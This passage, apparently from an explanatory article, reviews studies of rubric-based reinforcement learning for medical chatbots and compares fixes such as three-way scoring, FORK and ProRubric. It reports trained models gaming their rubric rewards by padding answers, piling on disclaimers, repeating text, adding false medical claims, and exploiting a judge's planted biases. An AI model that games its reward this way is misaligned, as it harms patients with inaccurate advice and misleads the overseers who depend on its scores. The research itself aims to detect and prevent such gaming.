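In each example, the verifier gives credit for a warning that the patient never receives. A chatbot trained on those verdicts earns no extra reward for giving the full warning, so training can encourage harmful omissions even though the rubric lists the right facts.

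Stricter instructions alone may not help, because the verifier's instructions already required an answer to meet every part of a criterion. The exception was for criteria that gave examples using "such as" or "including", where an answer did not have to mention everything listed. If a physician wrote "Lists the symptoms of serotonin syndrome, including confusion and a fast heartbeat", an answer could therefore pass by mentioning only one of those two symptoms. Splitting the criterion would avoid this.

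The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made each type of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these mistakes reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. GPT-5.4 was also part of the panel that had rejected the credits, so its explanations aren't an independent check on the panel.

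### When the rubric leaves faults out

The other problem remained even with the strong verifier. The panel's judges compared the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained using that verifier. When they had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

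| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The contents of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Those that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout, carried 90.2% of the weight. Faults are harder to list in advance, and criteria that reward their absence, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria," carried only 8.6%.

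The trained model earned its extra reward mainly by including more content. By weight, it met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

Answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, and longer answers contained more false claims. The researchers compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). The model may have made more errors simply because it made more claims. If each claim had a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 20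 claims would have a 54% chance of being free of errors, and one with 55 claims would have a 19% chance.

One false statement about a drug can matter to a patient even when many true ones surround it, so a reward has to discourage false statements as well as the omissions that were so common on herbal websites.

The decline was smaller on HealthBench questions. The trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points and its factual correctness by 0.42, while its safety rating barely changed. HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on the absence of faults. But the model had trained on the other rubrics, so this result doesn't show that training on HealthBench's rubrics would have been safer.

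### What this means for the three views

The strong-verifier result is the hardest to reconcile with the criteria view. GPT-OSS-120B applied criteria about as well as the frontier models did, yet training against its verdicts produced answers that those models rated lower. The result is strongest as evidence against long, machine-written lists of things to include. A short, heavily weighted list of dangerous errors and omissions, chosen by physicians, might do better, but the experiment did not test one.

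Padding probably raised the reward because each extra fact had some chance of meeting a criterion. The manner view would also predict longer answers with more disclaimers and more errors, but the cause here was different, since the reward came from rubrics instead of votes and criteria about style and communication carried only 11.3% of the weight. A verifier's biases can add to the problem. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a judge various biases while training a chatbot on HealthBench questions. The chatbot began exploiting a bonus for kindly phrases of blessing at step 68 and one for self-praise only at step 460.

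The judges working without the rubric also complicate the manner view, because they had been through preference training yet marked down the longer answers for factual errors. But their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. This suggests that frontier judges can put accuracy above length when instructed to, but not that they would do so unprompted.

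A better verifier cut false credit sharply and reduced the fall in overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 points to about 0.95, which supporters of the good-enough view can cite. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask physicians to compare the trained and original answers, so the evidence of declining accuracy rests on three language models. Those models matched medical experts fairly well on whether an answer met a given criterion, but finding false claims without a list of criteria is a different task.

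The strong-verifier runs also used only the 7-billion-parameter model, with one run per subject. A frontier model's answers would probably still grow longer, but they might lose less accuracy because the model might fill the extra space with true statements.

### Negative credit for wrong statements

Under an ordinary yes-or-no criterion, a wrong statement scores zero, the same as saying nothing, so the chatbot loses nothing by guessing. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each criterion 1 if the answer covers it correctly, 0 if the answer omits it and −1 if the answer gets it wrong.

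Suppose a chatbot has a probability p of being right about a point. With yes-or-no scoring, adding the statement earns p points on average, which is never a loss. With the three-way scoring it earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so the statement pays only if it is more likely right than wrong. Even odds are far too low a standard for advice about drugs. If a wrong statement cost k points, the chatbot would gain only when p exceeded k/(1 + k), so a penalty of 9 would require it to be right more than 90% of the time.

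In the running example, an answer that called St John's wort safe with sertraline would get −1 on the criterion about serotonin syndrome, and the original Answer B, which never mentions the interaction, would get 0. These scores rank the two answers correctly, but they also mean that a chatbot unsure about an interaction scores better by not mentioning it, unless the criteria also penalize omitting a vital warning.

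Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,166 questions, about 90% of them medical. The untrained model scored 6.3 on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. Training with yes-or-no scoring raised this to 32.7, and training with three-way scoring instead raised it to 36.4. Compared with yes-or-no scoring, three-way scoring also raised the model's average over six medical tests from 49.3 to 51.5 and made its answers late in training about 9% shorter.

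GPT-4.1 graded HealthBench-Hard, and the comparison used one training run for each method. The project's two medical experts rated the criteria, not the chatbot's answers. The large gain is also mostly confined to HealthBench-Hard, the test that uses rubrics. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model with their full method, which adds a judge to compare answers whose scores tie. Its HealthBench-Hard score rose from 9.5 to 33.2, but its scores fell on three of the other five medical tests. This could mean the model learned more about writing fuller answers than about medicine.

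### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a reward called FORK that discourages irrelevant padding, which a penalty attached to a criterion doesn't do. FORK splits an answer into units of about one sentence, and a language model judges which are both factually correct and necessary. Precision is the share of units that pass, and recall is the usual weighted share of criteria met. In its simplest form, the reward is the harmonic mean of the two, the same formula that Xie and colleagues used for their factual reward.

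Suppose an answer has ten sentences, six of them correct and necessary, and meets 60% of the rubric. Its ordinary reward and its FORK reward are both 0.60. If the chatbot adds twenty sentences, three of them useful, and the answer then meets 75% of the rubric, the ordinary reward rises to 0.75. But precision drops to 9/30, or 0.30, so the FORK reward falls to 0.43.

Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same medical questions as Mahmoud's team. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, without seeing the rubric.

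| Reward used in training | Preferred to the original model | Average length in characters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Criteria only | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Criteria plus two general ones, on necessity and correctness | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Criteria with more weight on absence of faults | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| A judge's overall preference | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The original answers averaged 2,432 characters. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, one model trained on criteria alone answered the question, signed off as "Qwen" and then started again, recommending the same three antihistamines four times in total.

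Adding a criterion that every claim be correct barely helped. Giving more weight to the existing absence criteria helped little more, perhaps because so few of them covered the faults that training produced.

A judge's overall preference did nearly as well as FORK, which gives some support to the view that such judges are good enough. But the comparison favors the overall preference, because training rewarded the chatbot when a language model judged its answers better than the original model's, and the test measured almost the same thing. The judge also had the rubric and was instructed to consider correctness and necessity.

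FORK mostly prevented the loss of accuracy but did not raise accuracy above the original model's. GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness 4.90 for the original model, 3.77 after training on criteria alone and 4.81 after training with FORK. The safety rating did improve, from 5.46 to 6.06. Language models made all these judgments, without physicians.

A further weakness of FORK in medicine is that it counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps meet a criterion in the rubric. If the rubric omits the fact that St John's wort can weaken birth control pills, FORK would count a warning about it as padding and lower the answer's precision. So although FORK could make a good rubric work better, it might make an omission in the rubric more harmful. It also scores a dangerous false sentence the same as a trivial false one.

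### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes much of the problem to scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points. A chatbot can miss the most important decision and make up the points with easier material. A small model trained this way answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One of them required that the advice to seek care not be buried in verbose text.

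The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than the effect of rewording an answer without changing its meaning.

Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care.

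Grouping the criteria would change the scores of the three answers about St John's wort. One group, worth 21 points, could contain the warning about serotonin syndrome, the advice about the prescriber and not stopping sertraline, and the requirement not to call the combination safe. The warning symptoms could form a second group worth 3 points, and kindness and layout a third worth 4. Answer C, which gives every warning but calls the combination safe, would then lose all 21 points, and its reward would fall from 0.71 to 0.25. Answer A would stay at 0.86 and Answer B would score 0.14. Answer C would then be below the average of 0.42, so training would make it less likely.

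The table shows results for a medical model with 4 billion parameters. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria. Appropriateness is its score on criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. These physician-agreed criteria were not used in training.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
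| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Ordinary training lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of those points, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. So the way the reward combines criteria matters. The researchers argue this against Mahmoud's team, who blamed what the rubrics left out.

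The same table also supports the explanation that criteria were missing. Adding a single criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points without any grouping. The researchers treat this result cautiously because the new criterion closely resembles what the test measures. Grouping and the new criterion helped more together than separately, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. The new criterion also carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group, so it was harder for a model to make up for failing it by adding easier material.

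Even the best of these rewards left the model's appropriateness score well below its starting level. Training it to imitate written answers worked better, with a score of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. The dataset's developers had generated six answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest on the rubric. Choosing the best of six gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of rounds of training against it, so rubrics may be safer for selecting training examples than for use as a reward.

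The coverage and appropriateness scores came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model. Its macro-F1 on HealthBench's physician-graded answers was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It also wrote the ProRubric groups, but groups written by another model gave a similar result. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the original model's in 67% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different company, preferred the original model's in 80%. Because the two judges disagreed, physicians would have to settle whether ProRubric improved on the original model.

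### When to stop training

A developer who can't fix the reward can at least stop training before the chatbot fully exploits it. The developer can't rely on the verifier's own score to decide when to stop, because with the weak verifier that score was still at or near its highest when training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure called the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge.

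The chatbot first answers a question with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the chatbot finds that same answer with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log P(answer given question) − log P(answer given question and rubric)],

with each log probability averaged over the tokens in the answer. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the chatbot has come closer to writing, unprompted, what it would write if it could see the criteria.

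Before training against the criteria, the medical model could already meet most of them. The panel scored it 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without. Training with the weak verifier never raised its score without the rubric above about 0.38, so the model could meet many of the criteria but often didn't unless it was given the rubric.

Across the four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could stop training at that point without paying for three frontier models to grade the answers. The same method worked in the medical runs with larger models. The researchers checked it against the panel, not against physicians.

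A developer can use the gap to detect a weak verifier but not an incomplete rubric, because the gap measures only how fully the chatbot has learned the criteria. With the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until the last step, even though by then judges who couldn't see the rubric preferred the original model. To detect that decline, the developer would need judges to compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric, and would need physicians to judge at least some of the medical answers.
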